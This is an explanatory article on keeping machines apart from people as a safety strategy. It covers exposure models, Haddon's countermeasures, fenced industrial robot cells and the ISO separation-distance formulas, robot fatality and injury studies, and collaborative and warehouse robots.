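# Keeping autonomous machines apart from people as a safety strategy

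## How separation prevents harm

Segregation is the safety strategy of keeping people and a machine from sharing the same space, time or channel, so that the machine's errors don't harm anyone. The standard example is an industrial robot arm that welds car bodies behind a steel fence. A drifting sensor or a programming mistake can make the arm swing the wrong way, but if no one is within reach, the failure only damages a car door and delays production. Driverless railways and automated mines rely on the same strategy, as do some plans for self-driving vehicles. Engineers have also proposed software versions for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions such as running programs, sending messages or making payments.

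An alternative to separation is to make the machine itself safer, with more reliable parts, better software and more testing. Most installations do some of both, so it helps to know what each contributes.

### The exposure model

A simple product is enough for this:

$$\text{expected harm} = T \times f \times p \times S$$

Here $T$ is the time the machine operates, $f$ is its rate of dangerous failures, $p$ is the chance that a person is exposed when such a failure happens, and $S$ is the severity of the resulting injury. Better machine behaviour lowers $f$. Segregation lowers $p$ and need not change $f$, so a robot arm behind a fence may swing the wrong way as often as before.

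In an invented example, a robot arm runs for 4,000 hours a year and makes a dangerous movement once every 2,000 hours, or twice a year. Without a fence, someone is within reach for a tenth of the running time, and each injury leads to an average of 20 lost working days. The expected harm is then 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4 lost days a year. A fence that keeps people out of reach for all but a thousandth of the running time reduces this to 0.04 days. To get the same result without a fence, the arm's makers would have to reduce dangerous movements to one every 200,000 hours, a hundredth of the original rate.

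On paper the two routes are equally good, but one of them is much easier to check. A log on the gate will show fairly soon how often people go in. Showing with 95% confidence that the arm fails no more than once in 200,000 hours takes, by the usual statistical rule of thumb, about 600,000 hours without a single failure. That is 150 years for one arm. (A fleet of 150 arms gets there in a year, provided nobody changes the software in the meantime.)

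The model is also easy to misuse. $p$ is the chance that someone is exposed *given that the machine is failing*, which can be far higher than the share of the day that people spend nearby, because people often go in when something has already gone wrong. Suppose that workers in the fence example spend 4 hours a year, a thousandth of the running time, inside the fence with the power on, always to free jammed parts, and that a half-freed jam makes a dangerous movement fifty times as likely. Those 4 hours then produce 0.1 dangerous movements a year with a person in reach, or 2 lost days. The fence has removed only half of the original harm, and nearly all of the remaining harm comes from those 4 hours.

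### Haddon's countermeasures

Much of the thinking behind segregation comes from research on road injuries, particularly that of William Haddon, an American physician who led the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon observes that cuts, burns and electrocutions can happen only when some form of energy reaches the body in an amount, or at a rate, that the body cannot take. There are therefore many points at which an injury can be prevented. Haddon listed ten strategies for energy in a 1970 paper called "On the Escape of Tigers", and by 1980 had extended the list to environmental hazards of every kind.

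The first four strategies act on the hazard at its source, by not creating it, creating less of it, preventing its release, or changing the rate or direction of the release. For the robot arm, this might mean doing the job some other way, buying a smaller arm, improving the controller, or fitting brakes. The fifth strategy is to separate the hazard from people in time or space; Haddon's examples include evacuation and walkways over or around a danger. The sixth is to put a material barrier between them, such as a surgeon's gloves or a childproof cap on a bottle of poison. The seventh is to change the hazard's basic qualities, as with a roadside pole that breaks away when a car hits it, and the eighth is to make people more resistant, as immunization does. The last two deal with damage that has already begun, first by countering it and then by repair and rehabilitation.

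Segregation covers the fifth and sixth of Haddon's strategies. Haddon earlier described the hallmark of the fifth as "the elimination of intersections of energy and susceptible structure", which is the same as the third factor of the exposure model.

These strategies work even when nobody knows exactly what causes the harm. Haddon points out that guards and electrical insulation prevent injuries whether or not anyone knows why people touch the machine or the wire, and moving residents away from a burning chemical plant protects them from fumes that nobody has identified. Similarly, the designer of a fence around a robot arm has to know how far the arm reaches, how hard it hits, and how far it could throw a part it is holding, but does not need to know why the controller might go wrong.

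Baker and Haddon (1974) concluded from this, in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, that the measure to choose is the one that reduces losses most, even if it has nothing to do with the most important cause. A good guardrail saves lives whether a crash begins with a drunk driver, a blown tyre or an icy road.

Separation is not always the best choice. Haddon rates closing swimming pools to keep children away from the polio virus, a kind of separation, below vaccination, because a vaccine does not depend on children continuing to behave differently. "Passive" measures, which protect people without any action on their part, are generally preferred to "active" ones, which need people's cooperation. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) observes that most of Haddon's strategies work passively, by changing the environment, and that attempts to change behaviour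 have often done less. Separation, his fifth strategy, can take either form. A footbridge over a railway is fairly passive, while a sign telling people to keep off the track is about as active as a measure can be.

### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety has its own ranking, which splits segregation in much the same place. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, lists five kinds of action in order of general effectiveness:

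1. elimination, which removes the hazard
2. substitution, which replaces it with something safer
3. engineering controls, which keep the hazard from reaching workers
4. administrative controls, which change how people work
5. personal protective equipment, such as gloves and hard hats

A fence is an engineering control, the third level in NIOSH's hierarchy of controls. It ranks no higher because the hazard still exists on the other side. Limiting access to dangerous areas or machinery is an administrative control, one level lower, so a rule against entering ranks below a fence even when both cover the same area of the factory floor. NIOSH ranks them this way because the top three levels work without much human interaction, while the bottom two need constant effort from workers and supervisors.

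British law ranks safeguards in a similar order. *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* give employers two ways to deal with a dangerous moving part: prevent access to it, or stop it before any part of a person enters the danger zone. Employers must enclose the part with fixed guards as far as practicable, then use other guards and protection devices, and then aids such as push-sticks, which keep the operator's hands away from a blade. They must provide information, training and supervision in addition to these physical safeguards.

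### Four means of separation

The line that separates the machine's area from people is the boundary, and there are four means of making one.

- A barrier physically blocks the way, like the screwed-on guards that HSE's *Introduction to machinery safety*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends first.
- Distance puts the hazard out of reach, as with overhead power lines.
- Time keeps machine and people apart by the clock, as when heavy trucks and cars use the same road at different hours, a possibility that Baker and Haddon raise.
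- Permission restricts who may enter and when, as in a permit-to-work system, where a worker needs formal authorization before starting a dangerous job.

Real boundaries usually combine a barrier with distance. Fingers can reach through a mesh fence that stands too close to a robot arm, so the British regulations require guards to be far enough from the danger zone. HSE's *Safe interventions* raises the option of guarding a whole section of a production line from a distance, as a "cell", if that is more practicable than guarding each moving part closely.

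In the hierarchy of controls, separation in time can be an administrative or an engineering control, depending on what enforces it. A timetable on the wall is administrative, while a switch that cuts the power whenever someone opens the gate is an engineering control. Permission alone is the weakest of the four because it doesn't physically stop anyone. However, unlike a plain fence, it can distinguish a trained maintenance worker from a visitor.

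### Crossing points

A boundary with no openings would be very safe, but it would make the machine inside useless. In a car factory, for example, car bodies have to reach the robot arm and leave it again, and someone has to load new programs, replace worn parts and free whatever gets stuck. Any useful machine therefore has at least one crossing point, a place where people, goods, data or money must pass through the boundary.

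People as well as car bodies need to get through the guards. HSE tells employers to make machines safe for setting up, clearing blockages, repairs and planned maintenance as well as for normal running. The British regulations require guards to be designed so that workers can fit parts and do maintenance, with access limited to the area where the work is. It also helps to ask in advance where people will need frequent access, a question included in HSE's guidance on interventions.

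Two devices do most of the work at such places. An interlock stops the machine when a gate opens and prevents a restart until it is closed. Lockout goes further: before anyone starts work on the machine, they cut its power and physically lock it off. HSE makes safe electrical isolation the first option, ahead of other methods of preventing an unexpected start. In the invented example, the 4 hours of clearing jams cost 2 lost days a year only because the power was on. If the workers lock it off first, the motors cannot drive the arm and nearly all of that harm goes away. (Not quite all, since a jammed part may still drop or spring loose.)

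Separation works only as long as people use the safety devices. A worker who has to stop a whole line to remove one bent part will be tempted to defeat the interlock. HSE warns that inconvenient or easily overridden safeguards encourage people to bypass them, and tells employers to find out why it is happening. NIOSH's criteria for a good engineering control include that users cannot modify it and that it does not make the job harder.

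Seat belts give some idea of how hard it is to get people to comply with safety devices. Baker and Haddon report that warning buzzers and lights in 1972 American cars had no substantial effect on belt use, and that most people found ways around them. Cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had completed a sequence that included handling the belts. This starter lock closely resembles an interlock on a gate, although a belt is not a boundary. In early results, about half of the drivers in those cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock.

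### Floridi's envelope

Enclosing a machine also makes its job easier. The philosopher Luciano Floridi builds an account of AI on this effect in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011). In robotics, a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space it can reach. Floridi extends the term to environments built to suit a machine's limited abilities, and calls building them "enveloping" the world around the machine.

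The stock example is the dishwasher. Floridi (2015), in *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that manufacturers build a small closed environment around a simple machine, rather than a robot that washes dishes at a sink as a person does. Car factories do this on a larger scale. Floridi wrote in the Financial Times that industry builds artificial environments around its robots instead of letting them loose in the world to build cars. The 2011 essay likewise attributes the progress of driverless vehicles to surroundings that had become more suitable for them.

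Floridi set out to explain why machines of little intelligence succeed and hardly discussed injury, though Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, later made the envelope a condition for accepting AI systems at all. But the same wall can both simplify a machine's surroundings and protect people. In a fenced cell, the car bodies arrive in the same position every time and nobody wanders through, so the arm meets fewer situations that its program does not cover. Enclosure can therefore lower the failure rate $f$ as well as the exposure $p$. As machines become more capable, they need less simplification, which weakens that reason for the wall, but protection remains a reason for as long as the machine can fail dangerously and hurt someone nearby.

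Floridi worries that people may bear the burden of this strategy, as technologies come to shape their surroundings and "constrain us to adjust to them" because they won't work otherwise. The 2015 version parodies this as a marriage. One partner, A, does more and more of the housework but is stubborn and intolerant of mistakes, while the other, H, is flexible and increasingly lazy. The marriage lasts because H arranges everything around A. A stands for smart machines and H for their users. Floridi also gives the example of a house with rounded walls and long-legged furniture to suit a robot vacuum cleaner, and admits to wanting a home that suited one better.

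The injury researchers Baker and Haddon had the opposite complaint, that society separated people from machines far too little. They attributed 10,000 pedestrian deaths a year in the United States to inadequate separation from traffic, and thought planners balked at the price of safer routes while ignoring the consequences of going without them. These positions are compatible, but they can conflict over something like a footbridge, which keeps pedestrians alive but makes them climb stairs so that cars need not slow down. Floridi would tolerate such adjustments where little is at stake, or temporarily until someone finds a better design, but footbridges tend to stay up for decades.

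## Fenced robot cells

A robot cell consists of a robot arm, the machinery around it, and the fence and other safeguards that protect people from both. Most of the engineering concerns the places where people or materials cross the fence.

### From the fence to the teaching mode

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's manual for its inspectors, distinguishes several spaces around a robot arm. The maximum space is everything the arm could reach. Designers can use steel stops or software to limit the arm to a smaller restricted space, and put the fence around that. The area inside the fence is an exclusion zone, which people may not enter while the machine can move.

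The gate in the fence has an interlock that stops the arm when the gate opens. The arm takes time to stop, so someone who opens a gate close to it could reach it while it is still moving. Designers therefore either place the gate far enough away or add a lock that holds it shut until the arm has stopped.

Car bodies need a much larger opening than people do, and they come through all day. Designers can put a light curtain there instead of a gate. This is a row of light beams that stops the robot arm when something interrupts them. Car bodies interrupt the beams too, so the control system has to ignore the curtain while each one passes, which engineers call muting. A person who slipped in beside a car body during muting might go undetected unless other sensors covered the gap.

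Cells also have emergency-stop buttons. Unlike the gate and the curtain, these work only when somebody presses them, so they are a backup for when a bystander sees trouble. They are of little use to someone who is working alone and is pinned by the arm out of reach of a button.

Restarting a robot with someone inside its cell is as dangerous as failing to stop it. Suppose a technician walks in, the gate swings shut, and a colleague who sees only that the line is idle starts it again. To prevent this, closing the gate must not restart the arm by itself; someone must also press a reset button. ISO 13855, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on positioning safeguards, covers where that button goes. It requires extra protection against a restart wherever a whole person fits inside the cell (ISO, 2024). Unless sensors monitor the interior, the designer must also ensure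 that nobody inside can reach the button over, under, through or around the safeguard. The person outside still has to know that the cell is empty, which can be hard to see in a large one.

OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker wiped a dirty reflector clean while the cell was in automatic mode. The sensor detected its beam again and sent the signal to resume. The robot restarted without anyone pressing a button and struck the worker.

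Lockout is the right safeguard for most maintenance because an interlock leaves the power connected and relies on the control system to hold the arm still. In a lockout, a padlock holds the power switch off, and the person at risk keeps the key. This would have prevented the injury in another of OSHA's examples, in which a worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch and the arm struck the worker's hand.

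Some jobs need the power on. For example, a programmer teaching an arm a new weld may have to stand next to it and steer it with a teach pendant, a portable control unit. The arm is then in manual mode, for which OSHA gives a speed limit of 250 mm per second. It moves only while the programmer holds a three-position switch in the middle position, so it stops if the programmer lets go or clenches the hand in fright. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, adds a mode selector that locks in each position, for example with a removable key. A programmer who keeps the key can be fairly sure that no colleague will switch the arm back to automatic.

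The fence no longer separates people from the robot when a programmer works inside the cell. The programmer is within the arm's reach the whole time, so safety depends on the arm moving slowly enough for the programmer to avoid it. OSHA warns that some of the safeguards that protect people in automatic mode may also be inactive.

### The separation distance

A light curtain doesn't block anyone. It has to stand far enough from the arm for the arm to stop before a person gets there, and ISO 13855 provides a formula for this separation distance. In the 2010 edition it reads:

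$$S = K \times T + C$$

- $S$ is the separation distance in millimetres, from the curtain to the nearest point of danger.
- $K$ is the speed at which a person, or a person's hand, approaches, in millimetres per second.
- $T$ is the time in seconds from the moment the curtain detects someone until the danger has ended, which normally means that the arm has stopped.
- $C$ is an extra distance in millimetres, to allow for how far a hand or arm can get through the curtain before the beams detect it.

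For a person walking at 1,600 mm/s towards an arm that takes half a second to stop, with an allowance of 128 mm, the result is:

$$S = 1{,}600 \times 0.5 + 128 = 928\ \text{mm}$$

The person walks the first 800 mm while the arm is stopping. The other 128 mm is the 2010 edition's allowance for a light curtain that can detect objects 30 mm thick, since fingers can pass a little way between the beams before the curtain reacts.

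The 2024 edition changes the notation. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new version as:

$$S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$$

$D_{DS}$ is the reaching distance associated with the protective device. It replaces $C$, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, and designers now calculate it from how far someone could reach over, through or under the curtain. $Z$ is a new term that covers factors such as measurement error and brakes that lose force. If $D_{DS}$ is 128 mm and $Z$ is zero, the result is still 928 mm, and each millimetre of $Z$ adds a millimetre.

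According to Pilz, the calculation starts with $K$ = 2,000 mm/s because hands move faster than legs, which here gives a distance of 1,128 mm. When the result exceeds 500 mm, the designer may use the walking speed of 1,600 mm/s instead, as long as the final distance is at least 500 mm.

The older notation is still used for robots. ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot cells (ISO, 2025), cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and a dated citation refers only to the edition cited.

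The safety distance depends on how fast a person walks and how quickly the machine stops, both of which engineers can measure. If either figure is wrong, the distance will be wrong too. The standard does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4,000 mm/s would cover the 928 mm in less than a quarter of a second, while the arm was still moving. Worn brakes can also make the distance too short, since each extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 mm to the distance required. OSHA therefore wants employers to recheck stopping performance and safety distances after installation. The standard also excludes thrown objects, which a light curtain cannot stop, so the cell needs a solid barrier wherever the arm could drop or throw a part.

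### ISO 10218 and the network connection

ISO published new editions of both parts of its robot standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 the finished cell, from design to disposal. Part 2 has requirements for most of the measures described above, including perimeter safeguards, emergency stops, restart interlocks and the prevention of trapping inside the cell. It applies only in industrial settings, where the employer keeps the public out and admits only working adults, so much of the separation happens before anyone reaches the cell.

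Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, thinks the biggest change is that the standard now states what careful readers previously had to infer. This matters most for safety functions, the parts of the control system whose failure would immediately increase the risk, such as the function that stops the arm when the gate opens. Nelson Shea (2025) reports in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. She expected ISO to withdraw the old edition in spring 2027. The United States has already adopted the new text in a 403-page national standard, which was published in full on 29 October 2025 (The Robot Report, 2025).

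A "cell" under the new standard does not have to have a fence. Nelson Shea defines it by the result, that people are safe from the robot, and counts light curtains, scanners and the robot's own safety functions as ways to get there. (Robots that work without a fence are the subject of the next section.)

The 2025 edition also adds requirements for cybersecurity. These matter even in a fenced cell, because a fence protects people only if the arm stays inside it, and a light curtain only if the arm stops in time. In a modern cell, software may control both. Designers can limit the arm's space with a software function instead of a steel stop, as OSHA notes, and programmers can work on some controllers from a remote station.

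An intruder who reached the safety settings over a network could therefore extend the arm's permitted space past the fence, or raise the speed limit so that the arm took longer to stop. If the stopping time in the worked case rose from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, the required distance would grow from 928 to 1,408 mm, but the curtain would still be at 928 mm. An engineer could make the same changes by mistake during a remote update, and the cell would look the same as before in either case.

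This should be difficult in practice, because the safety-related parts of a control system have to meet stricter rules for design and testing than the rest. OSHA also suggests comparing checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to detect changes since the last inspection. This check works only if someone does it, and an arm can do a lot of damage between inspections. A steel stop bolted to the base of the arm avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on those settings.

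### The 1984 death in Michigan

In the accident reports, people usually get past safeguards on foot. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), from the US Centers for Disease Control, describes how a robot fatally injured a 34-year-old operator at a Michigan die-casting plant in July 1984. The robot took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and put them into a press, in a cycle of about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate ran along two sides of the space the robot could reach. The operator had 15 years' experience in die casting and had finished a one-week robot course, which covered safety, about a month earlier.

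At about one o'clock, the worker went past the rail while the robot was running. Nobody knows why, but he had an air hose with him and may have wanted to clean scrap metal off the floor. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, stalled, and kept pressing on his chest. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, report that the worker at the next machine came to look only after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Colleagues tried several times to free the trapped man with a teach pendant, and succeeded only after someone fetched a second pendant from another robot. He died five days later.

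The gate's interlock played no part because he didn't use the gate. He may have climbed over or through the rail, or walked around it. The rail left an opening 32 inches (81 cm) wide between the gate and the die-casting machine, and another of 19 inches (48 cm) at its far end. CDC remarked that the rail was "probably less effective in preventing deliberate entry than unintentional entry". The company later replaced the rail with a chain-link fence that also closed the gaps.

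Sanderson and colleagues thought the operator's own behaviour may have been the major factor. His trainers had told him not to go in while the robot was running, and coworkers who had seen him do it had also warned him. But the 81 cm opening was about as wide as a door, and a company that knows its operators sometimes go inside has some reason to close it. Closing it would also fit the paper's recommendations, which include a fence that completely encloses the robot.

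The company had installed the steel pole to stop the arm if it swung out of control, but the pole created a place where the robot could crush someone. Neither the operator nor the management seems to have recognized the danger, perhaps because people watch the working end of a robot and not its back. Sanderson and colleagues advised against such poles altogether.

The paper also compares the Michigan case with four earlier deaths in Japan. One worker climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running, and another climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. A third restarted the robot before he or she was completely clear of it. In the fourth case, one worker started a welding robot without realizing that another was still inside. The first two went around the interlock, as the Michigan operator did, and the other two died because someone could start the machine while a person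 was within its reach. According to the paper, all five victims had experience and training, and all had gone in to fix a problem.

Five cases are very few, but they suggest that better training alone would not solve the problem. Sanderson and colleagues did not consider fences a complete solution either, since people sometimes climb them. They mention a trend in some European countries at the time towards less guarding, which was meant to avoid giving workers a false sense of security and to develop their self-discipline. The Michigan operator's case is evidence against that idea, because his rail relied mostly on self-discipline to keep him out.

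### Deaths and injuries since 1992

The broadest study of robot deaths, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), uses the US government's census of fatal work injuries, which contains a short description of each death. Layne searched for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to check that a robot was really involved. This check is necessary because a word search can also return deaths that robots didn't cause. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot", for example, include a worker who died of natural causes as well as one whom a robot arm crushed in February 2024.

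Layne found 41 deaths involving robots in 26 years, 34 with stationary robots and seven with mobile ones. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it hit or caught the victim. Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 24 cases (59%). Of the 17 descriptions that give the type of maintenance, 12 involved freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A full lockout seems like a lot of trouble for such small interruptions. Layne recommends keeping people out of guarded areas, and shutting off and locking out all power during non-routine work.

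The count of robot deaths is probably too low. Layne believes the search missed some because robots had no separate code and some descriptions contained little detail. The share of deaths that occurred during maintenance rose from 42% in the first 13 years to 73% in the last 13, but the descriptions also became longer and more detailed, so much of the rise may come from better record-keeping.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) identified 77 nonfatal robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 from OSHA's severe injury reports, which employers must file when a worker is hospitalized, has an amputation or loses an eye. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of the accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and mostly caused leg and foot fractures.

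Amputations are naturally prominent in these reports because an amputation is one of the injuries that trigger a report. Even so, the finger injuries suggest a weakness in cells designed to keep out whole bodies. A fence can keep a person out but still have a slot for parts that is large enough for a hand. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs.

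The newest figures include much milder injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical treatment or at most seven days off work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of them. Another 21% came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, which no fence would have prevented. The researchers judged, from descriptions only one to three sentences long, that about three quarters of the claims involved robot arms that shared a workspace with people. Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and claims for more than a week off work fell by 61%.

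### The missing denominator

All of these studies count failures. They don't measure how many injuries fences and interlocks prevented, because nobody files a report when a worker opens a gate and the arm stops.

To turn the counts into rates, researchers would need to know how many robots were running and how often people went near them. For example, Layne's data are compatible with maintenance making up either 2% or 20% of the hours that people spent around robots. An hour of maintenance would be about 70 times as deadly as an hour of other work if the share were 2%, but less than 6 times as deadly if it were 20%. Both percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that every death without a mention of maintenance happened during other work.

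Deaths stayed roughly level, with 19 in the first half of Layne's period and 22 in the second. Over about the same time, annual worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell, perhaps by a lot, although the installation figures are for the whole world and the deaths only for the United States. Better separation is a plausible reason, but robots also became more reliable over those years, which would reduce deaths even if the fences had stayed the same. The fall in Ohio's claims could have the same explanations.

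Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate for 1977 of one accident a year for every 40 robots. This is a useful baseline for Swedish factories of the 1970s, but it doesn't measure the effect of fences, because it doesn't compare fenced robots with unfenced ones. That comparison would be hard to make today, since few employers would leave a fast, heavy arm unfenced to create a control group.

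Gate records could fill part of the gap. If enough factories combined their logs of gate openings with their injury records, researchers could calculate injuries per thousand entries and see whether entering to free a jam is more dangerous than entering to change a tool. Sanderson and colleagues asked for better counts of both robots and injuries in 1986, but in 2023 Layne was still searching accident descriptions for the word "robot".

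## Robots that work without a fence

A fence costs money, takes up floor space, and gets in the way of any job that a person and a robot have to share. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez of Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots, said a warehouse cannot use 150 robots if each of them needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those are feet, the walls would enclose about 2,800 square metres in total. Diez was promoting a robot designed to work without them, but his point about floor space is fair.

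Some jobs also need a person's hands. On an aircraft fuselage, for example, some fasteners are much harder to reach than others, so a robot could do the easy ones and leave the rest to a worker. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* considers three ways to arrange this: a fence, fixed sensors, and a safety zone that moves with the robot. The robot has to stop whenever the worker goes inside the fence.

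The main rules for sharing a workspace with robots come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) call it the first comprehensive framework for safe collaborative operation and report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates part of it. The specification allows a robot to stand still while someone is in the shared space, or to move while a worker guides it by hand. Two other methods let the robot keep working by itself near people. Speed and separation monitoring keeps it at a distance from them, while power and force limiting allows only gentle contact.

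### A protective distance that moves

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away the nearest person is, and the control system slows or stops the robot before the two can meet. The calculation resembles the one for a light curtain in a fixed cell, except that the robot may be moving towards the person, so its own travel counts too. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which amounts to:

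$$S = v_h \times (t_1 + t_2) + v_r \times t_1 + B + C + Z$$

- $S$ is the protective distance.
- $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other.
- $t_1$ is the time the system takes to react, and $t_2$ the time the robot then takes to stop.
- $B$ is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- $C$ allows for a person's reach, as it does for a light curtain.
- $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person.

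Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is coming the other way at 1 m/s. The system needs 0.1 seconds to react and the robot 0.3 seconds to stop. If it brakes evenly, it covers another 0.15 m while braking. With 0.2 m for the two allowances together, the result is:

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09\ \text{m}$$

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 m of this. A slower robot needs less room, mostly because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to walk. At 0.25 m/s, with the same brakes, about half a metre is enough.

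Robots therefore often slow down gradually as someone approaches. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors a protective field close to the robot and a warning field around it. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are clear and stops when someone enters the protective field. While someone is in the warning field, the robot's speed falls linearly as they get closer. If the fields end 1.1 m and 3.1 m from the robot, it runs at half speed when a person is 2.1 m away.

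This slowing and stopping delays production. The robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation* had a spherical stop zone around each segment of its arm. The zones grew as the arm sped up, and the system recalculated them ten times a second. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety stops. That delay is probably worth accepting where people have to come close all day, but not where they come in once a week.

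The calculation also depends heavily on how fast designers assume people move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a top speed of 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With the paper's other figures, that gives a distance of about 0.35 m, which the paper describes as conservative. ISO 13855 starts from 2 m/s, which would increase the distance to about 0.63 m.

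Other figures change as the robot ages. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the required distance between robot and person starts at about 1.9 m. Weaker braking then adds 0.70 m, a slower reaction 0.16 m and less certain sensing 0.10 m, for a total of 2.86 m. A person 2 m away is then 0.86 m too close, but a robot that still uses the old figures will keep moving at full speed.

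A fence works even if everything inside it has failed. Without one, sensors and software have to keep people and the robot apart, so a single fault could both send the arm the wrong way and prevent it from stopping for a person. In the exposure model, the failure rate $f$ and the exposure $p$ would no longer be independent. Designers can reduce this risk with a safety scanner and a safety controller that are separate from the robot's ordinary software, but those devices have to be very reliable.

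### Contact below the injury threshold

Power and force limiting allows people within the robot's reach. It lowers the severity $S$ in the exposure model rather than $p$, so it is more an alternative to segregation than a form of it.

The robot may touch someone while moving, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, as long as the collision transfers less energy than a threshold for that part of the body. Treating the body as a spring turns the threshold into a speed limit:

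$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k}} \sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}}$$

Here $F_{max}$ is the largest force permitted on the body part, and $k$ is the body part's stiffness. The effective masses $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the masses that the robot and the body part behave as if they had in the collision.

For a rough idea, take a blow to the chest with a limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective body mass of 40 kg. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg may then move at 0.31 m/s, about a fifth of walking speed. If it picks up a part that raises its effective mass to 40 kg, the limit drops to 0.20 m/s. (These are illustrative figures.)

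A robot that works without a fence may have to move slowly all the time. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, designers typically set one speed, low enough for the worst possible collision at that workplace, which lengthens every cycle. The paper proposes using cameras and AI to locate people's body parts, and speeding the robot up when all of them are far enough away.

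A robot that carries heavy loads may still need a fence, because a speed slow enough to be safe may be too slow to be useful. Limiting its speed also doesn't prevent a load from falling on someone's foot. Sharp tools are dangerous because they concentrate force on a small area. A force of 140 N spread over 10 square centimetres of rubber padding is a firm push, but the same force on a tip of one square millimetre produces a thousand times the pressure and pierces skin. Slowing the robot doesn't help much, because a blade can cut with far less force than that.

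Whether a robot arm is safe depends partly on what it holds. Nelson Shea defines a "robot application" to include the tool, the program, the intended use and the workpiece. An arm handing out plastic caps is therefore a different application from the same arm trimming them with a knife, which may well need a fence.

It is hard to tell whether removing fences has led to more injuries. Of the Ohio claims that Suresh and colleagues examined, 336 involved an uncaged robot and 150 a caged one, but the reviewers could not determine which kind was involved in the other 590. These are also counts, not rates. If Ohio's factories had three uncaged robots for every caged one, the 336 and 150 claims would amount to more claims per caged robot than per uncaged robot.

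### Robot floors in warehouses

Many warehouses still keep people and robots mostly apart. Wheeled robots carry shelves of goods across a floor that people normally stay off, and bring them to stations at the edge, where workers pick out the items customers have ordered. At an Amazon warehouse that Fortune (2019) visited, the robot floor was behind a chain-link fence. Amazon had more than 200,000 of these robots at the time.

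People still have to go in when a toy falls off a shelf or the robots get into a traffic jam. Shutting down the whole floor for one toy would be expensive, so the worker Fortune followed wore a belt that made the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change their routes. The belt in effect creates a small exclusion zone that moves with the worker. It also means the robots don't have to recognize a person between rows of tall shelves, which is difficult. But it protects only people who wear one, so someone has to make sure that nobody goes in without it.

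Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran used annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres for 2016 to 2020 to study whether such robots make warehouse work safer. They separated severe injuries, which made people miss work, from non-severe ones such as sprains, which often led to lighter duties but no missed work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that centres with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe injuries than traditional centres.

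Suppose a traditional centre has 100 injuries of each kind in a year. At these rates, a similar centre with robots would have 60 severe injuries and 177 non-severe ones, so 40 fewer people would miss work but 37 more would get hurt overall. A manager who tracks only lost working days would see only the improvement.

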